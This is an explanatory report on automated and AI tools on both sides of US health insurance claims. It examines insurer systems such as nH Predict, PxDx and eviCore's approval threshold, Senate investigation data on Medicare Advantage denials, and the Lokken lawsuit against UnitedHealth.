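# AI on Both Sides of Health Insurance Claims: Automated Denials and Automated Appeals

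## How coverage decisions and appeals work in American health insurance

American health insurers check requests for care, and later the bills, against the plan's terms and a medical standard, and they refuse some of them. A refusal is usually called a denial, and the patient or the provider (the hospital, clinic, nursing facility or clinician that delivers the care) can contest it through an appeal. Insurers now use software to sort and review requests. Providers use it to write requests, pick billing codes and draft appeals, and some patients use chatbots to write their own appeals. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from a health policy research organization, describes all three groups using AI.

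The process is much older than these tools, and it sets the deadlines and payments that make them worth buying.

### Types of plan

Traditional Medicare, the federal program for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, pays providers directly. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to provide the same benefits. These plans must cover whatever traditional Medicare covers, but they can require approval first. *Medicare Advantage appeals process explained*, a guide from the American College of Allergy, Asthma and Immunology, says the plans often use that power to delay or deny necessary care. The college represents doctors, who have a financial interest in getting claims paid. States run Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes, and either pay providers themselves or contract with managed care plans.

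Most people of working age get coverage through an employer. According to KFF, most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, where the employer pays claims with its own money and typically hires an insurer to administer them. The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) governs these plans and exempts them from most state insurance law. Other people have a policy that their employer bought from an insurer or that they bought themselves, often on the marketplaces that the Affordable Care Act created.

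### From the hospital to the nursing facility

Suppose an 80-year-old woman with a Medicare Advantage plan breaks her hip. After a surgeon repairs it, the hospital's doctors want to send her to a skilled nursing facility for rehabilitation, a form of post-acute care.

The hospital first needs prior authorization, meaning the insurer must decide before care begins whether the plan will cover it. Hospital staff send the insurer the surgeon's notes and the therapists' assessments. Insurers cannot look at the medical record directly, so they work from summaries that non-clinical staff often prepare. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) identifies this as a weak point. The insurer can approve the request, ask for more documents, approve less than the hospital wanted, or refuse.

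Since January 2026, the insurer has had seven calendar days to answer a standard request and 72 hours to answer an urgent one, and the woman may be in a hospital bed while she waits. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, set these limits, which TechTarget reported when they were made final. Plans on the federal marketplace are exempt. Insurers can still take longer in some cases. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Oklahoma cut its own limit from 14 days to seven but kept the option of up to 14 more when it asks for further clinical information (BCBSOK, *We're Reducing Prior Authorization Response Times for Medicare Members*, 2025).

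If the insurer agrees to cover the stay, it usually approves an initial number of days, then asks the facility for progress notes before approving more. During this process, called concurrent review, some insurers have used predictions of how long a patient will need care, such as those from naviHealth's nH Predict.

When the insurer decides that a patient in rehabilitation no longer needs daily skilled care, the facility must give her written notice at least two days before coverage ends. Medicare Advantage members can then make a fast-track appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an outside body that reviews care under contract to Medicare. In the equivalent appeal in traditional Medicare, the patient must file by noon of the next calendar day and the reviewers have 72 hours, according to a CMS training chart (2024). Under either program, she has very little time to find out what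 her record contains.

After the patient leaves, the facility codes the diagnoses and services from the stay and sends the insurer a claim. The insurer reviews the claim too, before or after paying it. It may conclude that the records do not support the severity the facility coded, or that the claim lacks an authorization number. An earlier approval therefore does not guarantee full payment.

### Medical necessity and administrative grounds

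To be covered, a service must meet the plan's standard of medical necessity for the individual patient. The woman with the hip fracture must need skilled nursing or therapy of a kind and frequency that she could not get at home. The decision may differ for two patients with the same fracture if, for example, one lives alone up three flights of stairs or has early dementia. Such checks are called utilization review, whether the insurer makes them before, during or after the care.

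Other denials have nothing to do with the patient's condition. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a chapter from the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, lists the common administrative grounds: the plan does not cover the service, the provider is outside the network, or the request is incomplete. If the request was only missing a code, the provider can often fix the denial by sending the form again, whereas a dispute over medical necessity means arguing about the patient's medical record.

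Many denials stem from administrative problems. Experian Health, which sells claims software, asked providers what triggers their denials, in a survey reported by HFMA, the association of hospital finance managers. Half named missing or inaccurate claim data, 35% named authorizations and 24% named inaccurate codes. These are shares of respondents, so they do not show what share of denials each cause produces. Administrative denials can also be hard to separate from medical-necessity denials. If a request lacks a therapist's note, an insurer could treat it as incomplete or as failing to show necessity.

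### The appeal ladder

Medicare Advantage appeals have five levels, according to CMS's flow chart *Medicare Managed Care (Part C - Medicare Advantage)*, which gives the dollar thresholds for 2026.

| Level | Who decides | How the case gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconsideration | The plan itself | The patient files within 60 days of the denial |
| 2. Independent review | An Independent Review Entity under contract to Medicare | The plan forwards the case automatically if it upholds its denial |
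| 3. Hearing | An administrative law judge | The patient files within 60 days; at least $200 in dispute |
| 4. Council review | The Medicare Appeals Council | The losing party files within 60 days |
| 5. Court | A federal district court | The losing party files within 60 days; at least $1,960 in dispute |

At each of the first two levels, the reviewer generally has 30 days to decide if the patient has not yet received the care, 60 days if the dispute is about payment, and 72 hours if the case is urgent. Because forwarding is automatic, a Medicare Advantage patient who loses the first appeal gets an outside opinion without doing anything more. A friend, relative, doctor or lawyer may help the patient at every level, according to *Medicare Appeals and Your Rights* from C2C, one of the review contractors.

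Private insurance has fewer levels of appeal. The patient first appeals to the insurer or plan, normally within 180 days of the denial. The plan must decide within 30 days for care not yet given, 60 days for care already given and 72 hours for urgent cases, though some employer plans split that time between two rounds. If the plan upholds a denial based on medical judgment, the patient has four months to request external review by an organization independent of the plan. The plan does not forward the case automatically. The outside organization has 45 days to decide, or 72 hours in an urgent case, and its decision binds the insurer. KFF credits the Affordable Care Act with extending external review to everyone with private coverage.

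### Who pays when a denial stands

The timing of a denial largely determines who bears its cost. If the insurer refuses prior authorization and the refusal stands, the patient goes without the care, accepts something cheaper or pays for it herself. If she stays in a nursing facility after the coverage end date on her notice and loses her appeal, she owes the daily charge. When the insurer denies a claim after the care is over, the provider more often bears the loss, because network contracts and Medicare Advantage rules generally stop a facility from charging the patient for a bill that the insurer rejected over the facility's own paperwork.

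A Medicare Advantage insurer receives a set monthly payment for each member, which is higher for members with more serious recorded diagnoses. Within a legal limit, it can use money it doesn't spend on care for administration and profit. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor interviewed in PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, called profiting from denials part of the business model. That is true of a single denied claim when the insurer would have paid it with its own money, but in a self-funded plan the savings go first to the employer, and the administrator earns fees.

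Insurers also have reasons to avoid denials, which take up reviewers' time, lead to appeals and anger customers. If a denial makes a patient leave rehabilitation too early, the patient may return to the hospital at the same insurer's expense. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that insurers have incentives both to approve and to deny care. They worry that AI makes it easier to deny or delay care by making each review cheaper.

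Under many payment arrangements, providers earn more when the bill records a sicker patient or a more complex service. KFF notes that AI records of patient visits can help providers assign billing codes that are paid at higher rates. A tool can raise revenue by finding a forgotten diagnosis or by exaggerating a mild one, and it is impossible to tell which happened from the payment alone.

### Three kinds of automation

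The oldest kind of automation is a fixed set of if-then rules that a person wrote in advance. A rule might approve a scan if the diagnosis is on a list and the patient has already tried a certain treatment, and otherwise send the request to a nurse. All the states and managed care plans that MACPAC interviewed used some automation, most often rules like these. Providers also use rules to check a request against the plan's policy before they send it. Anyone with access to a rule can see why it led to a decision, but a mistake in the rule affects every patient whose request it handles. One patient advocate told MACPAC that a coding error in a state's algorithm led to denials for large numbers of people.

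Developers fit a predictive model to past cases with known outcomes rather than writing out its steps. For a new case, the model produces an estimate, such as the likely days of care or the probability that an insurer will deny a claim. Insurers use such models to look for fraud and to pick out requests they can approve quickly. Providers use them to predict denials and choose which ones to appeal. Much of the controversy over insurers' models arises because the estimates are based on what happened to similar patients, while medical necessity must be judged for the individual patient. Mello and colleagues warn that if the past cases include wrongful denials, the model can treat them as correct and repeat the errors.

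Large language models (LLMs), which read and write text, are the newest kind of AI used in coverage decisions and appeals. Insurers use them and related text tools to extract facts from faxed records and summarize files for reviewers. Providers use them for visit notes, authorization requests and appeals. MACPAC cites a case study in which generative AI cut the time needed to draft a request letter for orthopedic surgery from 1–2 hours to 10 minutes. Almost all patient use of AI involves LLMs. Patients supply their medical information, plan documents and clinical guidelines, and get back a letter. Some services charge a fee and others are free.

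A single product may combine all three, so the phrase "AI denied the claim" can describe different events. An LLM might extract a diagnosis from a note, a fixed rule might find that the diagnosis fails a criterion, and a doctor might then sign the denial. The insurers and states that spoke to MACPAC said their tools only approve requests or refer them to a clinician, except for one state that automates some administrative denials. Mello and colleagues are still concerned, because a reviewer who starts from an AI summary may already have an answer in mind.

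### How common the tools are

The broadest count of insurers using AI comes from state regulators. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), covers 93 companies in 16 states, of which 78 (84%) used AI or machine learning for some purpose. The companies answered between November 2024 and January 2025, according to NAIC's May 2025 announcement, and were mostly large. Each had over $250 million in premiums nationwide or a significant share of a market.

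NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) counts AI use broadly. The regulators excluded fixed rules but deliberately included generalized linear models, a statistical method decades older than chatbots. They also counted AI used in marketing and pricing, as well as in claims.

Figures by task are more useful, but people often misreport them. Mello and colleagues write that 37% of insurers reported using AI for prior authorization, 44% for deciding claims and 56% for utilization management. According to the survey's own counts, those percentages include insurers that only planned to start within a year.

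| Task | Already in production, of 93 | Planned within a year | Share usually quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 18 (19%) | 16 | 37% |
| Claims adjudication | 31 (33%) | 10 | 44% |
| Utilization management | 42 (45%) | 10 | 56% |

Even these counts are rough. In the same survey, 29 of the 76 companies that sell individual policies reported having a tool in production that reviews prior authorization requests for approval, which is hard to reconcile with the overall count of 18. Only nine of the 76 were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for denial, and four of those had it in production. The survey covered only individual, employer-group and student policies, not Medicare Advantage, the type of plan in the hip-fracture example.

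The largest sample of hospitals comes from a federally funded survey that ran from April to September 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of 2,080 hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records. Of those users, 61% applied it to billing, up from 36% a year earlier. That 61% is roughly 43% of the full sample. Hospitals in multi-hospital systems were far more likely to use predictive AI for some purpose (86%) than independent ones (37%).

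Figures from 2026 are more specific but come from a smaller sample. The research firm Eliciting Insights polled executives at 120 health systems. *Where AI Adoption Is Growing for Health Systems* (Asser, 2026) reports that 36% of the systems used AI for coding. The share using AI to prepare appeals of technical (administrative) denials rose from 14% to 21% in a year, and the share using it for clinical appeals rose from 15% to 19%. With 120 respondents, the rise in clinical appeals amounts to about five health systems. In the same poll, 25% used AI to predict denials, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*.

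Individual doctors report similar levels of AI use. In January and February, 1,692 physicians answered the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of those asked about specific uses, 28% used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes. Among physicians who thought automated prior authorization was relevant to their practice, 43% were using it or expected to within the year.

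Some reported figures are much higher, usually because of how the question was worded. Fierce Healthcare's *Adoption of AI for hospital RCM surges* reports that 80% of health systems were "exploring, piloting or implementing" generative AI for billing and payment in 2025, according to a survey that HFMA ran with AKASA, a health technology company. That figure would include hospitals that had only started looking at products. The only evidence on patients' use of AI for appeals is very indirect. In the American Medical Association's survey, 30% of physicians guessed that most of their patients use AI for health questions of any kind, not specifically for appeals.

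## What investigations and internal documents show about denial algorithms

Surveys can measure how many insurers use AI but show little about how a tool affects a particular claim. The main evidence on that comes from journalists, Senate investigators and court filings, and most of it concerns three systems. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need post-acute care. Cigna's PxDx checks bills for routine tests. eviCore, which reviews requests for insurers, uses software to decide which requests need human review.

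The companies behind all three say a clinician makes every denial that is based on medical grounds, and the investigations did not find software issuing such a denial on its own. The dispute is about how much the software influences the clinician's decision.

### How nH Predict works

naviHealth manages post-acute care for Medicare Advantage insurers. Its founder, Tom Scully, who had run Medicare under George W. Bush, built it around an algorithm he acquired with a small analytics firm. He saw patients staying 20 days in nursing homes because Medicare's rules allowed it, and naviHealth offered to manage their care after they left the hospital in return for a share of the savings. In May 2020 it was bought by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. naviHealth has also worked for Humana and many regional plans.

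Much of what the public knows about the tool comes from four investigations in the health news outlet STAT. Ross and Herman (2023) drew on internal documents and messages, court records, and interviews with current and former staff, most of whom spoke anonymously.

A naviHealth care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, other medical problems, age, living situation, and physical and mental abilities. The questions include how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon, whether he can read and understand a newspaper, and how much help he needs to get to the toilet. The software then finds similar people in a database of about six million past patients and produces a six-page report that estimates the patient's needs, length of stay and target discharge date. Coordinators ran the tool while the patient was in the hospital and again when he reached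 the nursing facility.

The estimate was 17 days for one man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing. The coordinator who ran it was skeptical but had no way to check it. naviHealth had published no study comparing its predictions with patients' outcomes, and would not say in detail whose records were in the database.

Outside experts raised two problems with the method. The biostatistician Ruth Etzioni pointed out that the prediction reflects an average, so patients who are sicker than average will tend to need longer stays. Past stays also ended for reasons other than recovery. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, noted that people leave nursing homes because they cannot pay or because their insurance is poor. In the data, a patient who went home on day 14 because her coverage ended would look like one who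 needed 14 days.

### From a prediction to a notice ending coverage

Suppose nH Predict estimates 17 days for the woman with the hip fracture. Her coordinator uses the estimate to help decide when to ask the facility for new records and review her case. Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, confirmed this in a sworn declaration filed with UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). She added that the coordinator makes the final decision on the schedule.

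Ross and Herman reported a stricter practice, in which naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date the tool projected. According to a training document, coordinators were to mention the tentative date at the first visit and discuss it again 24 to 48 hours before a denial.

At the review, the coordinator can approve more days or refer the case to a medical director, a physician who alone can deny coverage. If the director decides the woman no longer meets Medicare's criteria, the facility gives her a notice that her coverage is ending. She can appeal, but winning may not gain her much time. One former coordinator said a supervisor told her to request updated records as soon as a patient won an appeal, and that another denial almost always followed. naviHealth replied that repeat denials can have good reasons, such as a ramp the patient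 needed at home being installed, and that it sometimes disagrees with the outside reviewer.

So the tool influences when a review takes place. Any influence on the outcome is harder to establish, and the best evidence for it is a single case. In June 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. nH Predict estimated a stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the estimate while asserting that she had recovered enough to lose coverage. Her medical notes showed that she could not dress or use the bathroom without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed payment for more than three weeks of care.

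Walter's case predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth and involved another insurer. It probably also appears in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), which describes an unnamed patient with the same estimate, the same month of admission and a denial on the same day of the stay.

In a 2020 UnitedHealthcare case, Dolores Millam had broken her leg, and her doctor had told her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. The nH Predict tool estimated a 15-day stay, and the denial notice arrived a couple of days after the projected date. Only that timing links the denial to the tool. An outside reviewer sided with UnitedHealthcare, but a judge then ordered the company to pay in full. By that time, Millam had gone home with a bill of almost $40,000.

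The timing of denials is weak evidence by itself, because if coordinators schedule reviews around the predicted date, denials will cluster there even if physicians ignore the prediction. Staff messages from 2021 are a little more informative. Coordinators in at least two states complained that physicians were ending coverage for patients the coordinators had marked as not ready to leave, including two who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor answered that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A senior manager at naviHealth told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read the whole file.

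### The 1% target

naviHealth also gave its coordinators a target tied to the tool. For 2022, they were to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict projected. For 2023, the company cut the margin to less than 1%, according to performance documents that Ross and Herman obtained.

The target applied to the combined total for all of a coordinator's patients. If the tool projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101, so one patient could stay much longer than projected if others left early. The 2023 document also counted "short stays," in which patients quickly returned to the hospital or chose to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention these. Short stays lower the total, so if the earlier target left them out, the change from 3% to 1% was less drastic than it looks.

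Coordinators cannot deny care, but the target could still lead to more denials. Every extra day a coordinator approves counts against her. If she refers the patient to a medical director and he ends coverage, she stays within the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist whom naviHealth fired in 2023, said her supervisors had pressed her about the target. The company had also faulted her for missing paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. Another coordinator had 27 patients at the time of the reporting, down from a recent 40.

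UnitedHealth did not dispute that the target existed. A spokesperson said it was one of several measures and used company-wide data, and that supervisors would look more closely at coordinators who missed it rather than punish them automatically. The company said it did not apply the target to any individual patient's care. A 2023 presentation showed coordinators meeting the target early in the year and missing it by the summer, so they could evidently exceed it, though at some risk to themselves.

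### UnitedHealth's account under oath

UnitedHealth has said since 2023 that nH Predict guides care and does not decide coverage. It gave its most detailed version of that position in a court filing on February 4, 2026, in a suit by patients. The company describes nH Predict as a planning aid that helps families and facilities prepare for discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. About 1,500 coordinators review continuing stays, and about 122 medical directors make the denials. The company says the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool.

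UnitedHealth's lawyers wrote in the filing that medical directors "have never relied on nH Predict" to deny prior authorization requests for admission to a facility, but Druga does not discuss what the directors relied on in the paragraph of her declaration that the lawyers cited. She says there that from 2019 until May 2023, naviHealth's workflow had reviewers run an nH Predict report when they referred a request for skilled nursing care to a medical director. Elsewhere she swears, in the present tense, that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care.

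For about four years, naviHealth therefore produced predictions for requests that were at risk of denial. Reviewers probably would not have run a report at that point if nobody was going to read it, though this does not prove that the physicians used the predictions. A current and a former employee had also told Ross and Herman that naviHealth used the algorithm to screen admission requests until mid-2023, which fits Druga's account.

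UnitedHealth also objected to giving the patients' lawyers the performance measures for coordinators, arguing that coordinators do not make denials. That is true, but coordinators still choose between approving more days and referring the patient to someone who can deny those days.

### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis," deals with bills for care patients have already received. ProPublica described it in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), using internal documents and interviews with former Cigna employees.

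Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one acceptable. Software checks the procedure and diagnosis codes on each bill against this list. Cigna automatically pays claims that match and sends the rest to a company doctor, who can sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

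Suppose a doctor orders a vitamin D test for a patient with thinning bones, but the bill lists only a routine checkup. The codes don't match, though the test may have been justified. A reviewer could find out from the medical record, but would need more than 1.2 seconds. The patient could appeal, but many people won't over a bill of a few hundred dollars. Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5% would.

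Cigna called ProPublica's reporting biased and incomplete. It says PxDx is simple sorting technology that does not use AI and that speeds up payment for common, inexpensive services. It also says nobody goes without care, because the review happens afterward. The claim about AI is fair, since PxDx is a set of fixed rules. Patients do receive the billed service before the review, but they may still have to pay for it. Neither point answers the main criticism, that the doctor's review was nominal. The documents support that criticism better than they support any estimate of how many denials were wrong. Some of the 300,000 claims may have been for tests the plans did not cover, and we cannot tell how many from the speed of the review.

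### eviCore's threshold

eviCore belongs to Cigna but also reviews prior authorization requests for rival insurers. ProPublica investigated it in *"Not Medically Necessary"* (Miller, Rucker and Armstrong, 2024). Its software estimates how likely each request is to win approval. If the estimate is above a threshold, the software approves the request at once. Otherwise, the request goes to a nurse or doctor. Former employees said that eviCore could adjust the threshold, which some of them called "the dial," to send more requests to reviewers and so produce more denials.

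Suppose the software receives 1,000 requests for heart scans and approves 700 with the threshold at 90%. If the company raises the threshold to 95%, the software approves only 500, and another 200 requests go to reviewers. If the reviewers deny one in ten of those, 20 more patients get a denial, although the software has denied nothing. eviCore says that it uses the software to speed up approvals, that clinicians make all the denials, and that its guidelines protect patients from unnecessary care. Even if all of that is true, the threshold would still affect the number of denials.

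Documents from CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, give dollar figures for a similar choice. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained the results of CVS's 2019 test of a model for automatically approving inpatient requests. One setting, meant to maximize savings, approved a request only if the staff time saved was worth more than the expected cost of approving care that a reviewer would have refused. The other setting was meant to maximize approvals.

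CVS recorded a "mistake" whenever the model approved a request that CVS staff thought the company should deny. The mistake rate was 1.5% on the first setting and 2.1% on the second. That difference added more than $8 million in medical costs across nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests. The first setting saved about $3.6 million overall, and the second lost more than $400,000. The mistake rate was 5.2% for post-acute admissions and 0.5% for acute hospital admissions. CVS staff suggested automatically approving only 2% of post-acute requests, compared with 12.2% for Medicare Advantage as a whole.

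CVS did not start using the model until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities. But the test shows why software that can only approve may still leave expensive care to human reviewers, who deny much more of it. Other CVS figures support this. In 2022, the company estimated that automating up to 174,000 reviews of inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 each. Its 225,000 denials of such claims had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each.

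A high threshold is defensible if the reviewers are right to refuse the extra requests. CVS's test could not show whether they were right, because it treated the reviewers' decisions as the correct answers.

Some evidence also suggests that eviCore did not keep tightening its review, at least for CVS. eviCore handles more than 60% of CVS's prior authorization requests. The subcommittee noted that denial rates for the services eviCore reviewed were stable from 2019 to 2022 and well below those for post-acute care. A threshold that was strict from the start would also produce a stable rate, so this does not rule out the former employees' account.

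### The Senate subcommittee's figures

The subcommittee began its inquiry in May 2023 and published its report on October 17, 2024. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, but its data came from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together covered nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. Staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages, including committee minutes, training materials and emails. They also obtained denial rates for each type of post-acute facility, which insurers do not have to publish.

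UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, while its rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. These rates cover denials before any appeal. The table breaks them down by facility. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide more intensive therapy than skilled nursing facilities do, and long-term acute care hospitals treat patients who remain critically ill for a long time. The combined rates for Humana and CVS are calculated from the counts in the report's appendix.

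| Insurer and year | Skilled nursing | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term acute care | All post-acute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare 2019 | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% | 8.7% |
| UnitedHealthcare 2022 | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% | 22.7% |
| Humana 2019 | 7.1% | 55.4% | 57.3% | 20.7% |
| Humana 2022 | 6.3% | 51.3% | 61.4% | 24.6% |
| CVS 2019 | 18.8% | 39.3% | 61.7% | 24.1% |
| CVS 2022 | 19.7% | 48.1% | 72.5% | 25.9% |

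UnitedHealthcare had by far the largest increase, but it started from a low base. Even in 2022, it denied a smaller share of skilled nursing requests than CVS did. The bigger change at CVS was in volume. Its post-acute requests subject to prior authorization grew by 57.5%, while enrollment grew by about 40%.

Combined denial rates can mislead when the mix of requests changes. Humana's combined rate rose even though its rates for skilled nursing and inpatient rehabilitation both fell, because it handled fewer requests for skilled nursing, which it rarely denied, and more for the other two types of care, which it often denied.

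The subcommittee highlighted a 54% rise in Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals between 2020 and 2022. Part of the rise was a rebound from the pandemic, when Humana had relaxed its rules, and the 2022 rate was only 7% above the 2019 rate. Staff found no document linking the rise to an algorithm, but they found that Humana had held training sessions on these hospitals for more than 100 reviewers in November and again in December 2021. In both sessions, the correct answer to the sample case was to deny it. In the December slides, Humana stressed that such care was a "high cost intervention." If the training caused the increase, reviewers denied more care without needing a predictive model.

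Senators later asked the insurers about their denials again. *Blumenthal and Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, reproduces a letter to Humana and notes that CVS and UnitedHealthcare were sent similar ones. The senators argue that two newer reports from the federal health department's inspector general closely match the subcommittee's findings. They cite those reports as evidence of the scale of the denials, not their cause.

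### Did nH Predict cause UnitedHealthcare's increase?

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations presented UnitedHealthcare's rising denial rate alongside its adoption of automated tools, including nH Predict, but did not conclude that the tool caused the rise. Its staff wrote that the data were troubling whether the decisions came from predictive technology or human discretion.

UnitedHealthcare denied about 22,200 post-acute requests in 2019 and about 74,500 in 2022. Roughly 31,300 (60%) of the 52,300 additional denials were for skilled nursing facilities. The other 40% were for inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals. Druga has sworn that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either of those, and she says the model contains data only from skilled nursing stays. If UnitedHealthcare had kept denying just 1.4% of skilled nursing requests, its combined denial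 rate would still have risen to about 13.4%.

One internal document is evidence against Druga's account. In notes to a January 2022 presentation about naviHealth, an unknown author wrote that a coordinator completes nH Predict in the hospital "to determine optimal" placement after discharge. If coordinators did that, a prediction that a patient would manage in a nursing facility could have counted against a request for a rehabilitation hospital. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the notes were wrong insofar as they suggested the tool decided admissions.

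Even for skilled nursing, the tool is only one possible cause of the rise in denials. The denial rate was 1.4% in 2019, 4.1% in 2020, 7.3% in 2021 and 12.6% in 2022. This is consistent with naviHealth's growing role, since it took on some of UnitedHealthcare's post-acute work in July 2019 and managed skilled nursing requests throughout 2022. But Ross and Herman found that naviHealth also had written rules that stopped frontline reviewers from approving requests for several groups of patients, including most permanent nursing home residents and people whose dementia affected their therapy. Those requests had to go to a physician. Two employees said the physicians usually denied them, which naviHealth disputed. It withdrew the rules in November 2023.

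UnitedHealthcare was testing a separate "auto authorization model" in early 2021. Committee minutes recorded faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate," meaning a higher rate of denials. The company attributed the increase to evidence the original reviewers had missed. The subcommittee noted that clinicians still made the denial decisions. The minutes do not show how much the model affected post-acute requests.

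Humana, by comparison, had used naviHealth since 2017, and its denial rate for skilled nursing fell slightly. This suggests that hiring naviHealth does not by itself produce a surge in denials, although the pandemic disrupted Humana's figures and the subcommittee could not establish how much the company's reviewers used predictive tools. Several former naviHealth employees similarly told Ross and Herman that they had found the algorithm helpful but objected to how managers applied it after Optum took over.

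A more basic problem with using the 22.7% figure as evidence about nH Predict is that it counts refusals to let patients into a facility, while the predicted discharge date and the 1% target concern how soon patients leave. The subcommittee did not publish a rate for stays cut short. The nearest public figure is for fast-track appeals against the ending of rehabilitation coverage, which Ross and Herman reported rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022. That figure covers all Medicare Advantage insurers, and enrollment was growing, so it cannot show the effect of one company's tool either.

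A direct test would compare each patient's predicted date with the date of the notice, the coordinator's recommendation and the physician's reasons. UnitedHealth holds those records. UnitedHealth Group said in its February 2026 filing that it had offered the patients' lawyers the files of a random sample of members, and that the lawyers had not responded.

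## What the lawsuits against insurers have established

Patients who sued UnitedHealth in 2023 won access to many of the company's records in March 2026, but no judge or jury has yet ruled on what those records prove. The central factual question, whether nH Predict replaced a doctor's decision, is still open in that case and in a similar one against Humana. A suit against Cigna over PxDx hasn't reached trial either.

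Most of the important rulings so far concern whether patients may sue and what evidence they may see. When an insurer asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes the patients' allegations are true and decides whether the law would then give them a remedy. If the case proceeds, the patients still have to prove those allegations.

### The Lokken family's case

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in federal court in Minnesota on November 14, 2023. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict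 to cut off care that its doctors should have assessed.

In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken entered a hospital in May 2022, that his records show the two fractures and that he had physical therapy in early July. It also admits that it did not cover the services he received after the denial, and says that appeals were filed on his behalf. It denies most of the other allegations or says it lacks the knowledge to respond. Both sides therefore agree that coverage ended but disagree about how the company decided to end it.

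The best-known number from the case is a "90% error rate," which spread again on social media in September 2026. Potter traces it to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of these denials were overturned on appeal, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest could be much lower, though some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal. The figure is an allegation about appealed denials, and no court has adopted it as a measure of the tool's accuracy.

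### Why the contract claims survived

*UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, a summary by the law firm AGG, lists seven claims that the patients brought under state law. Two are contract claims, one for breaking the contract's terms and one for breaching the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. The law reads this covenant into contracts to bar either side from undermining what the other was promised. The other five claims allege unjust enrichment, bad faith by an insurer, negligence per se (negligence shown by breaking a statute), deceptive insurance practices and unfair competition.

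UnitedHealth argued that federal law preempted, or displaced, all seven claims. Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota agreed about five of them in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), issued on February 13. The Medicare Act has a broad preemption clause, and he asked whether each state-law claim would regulate the same subject matter as the Act. A claim for insurance bad faith, for example, would have a court apply a state's standard for how an insurer should handle claims, when Medicare already has its own.

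The two contract claims survived because they rest on the company's own promise. UnitedHealthcare's Evidence of Coverage, the document that gives each member the plan's terms, stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. A court can rule on whether the company kept that promise by reading the document and finding out who made the decisions, without applying a state standard for good claims handling.

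Tunheim also found all the claims so closely tied to a claim for benefits that the patients would ordinarily have to finish Medicare's appeals before suing. He excused the patients from this requirement because he considered further appeals futile. UnitedHealth still lists the failure to finish those appeals among its defenses.

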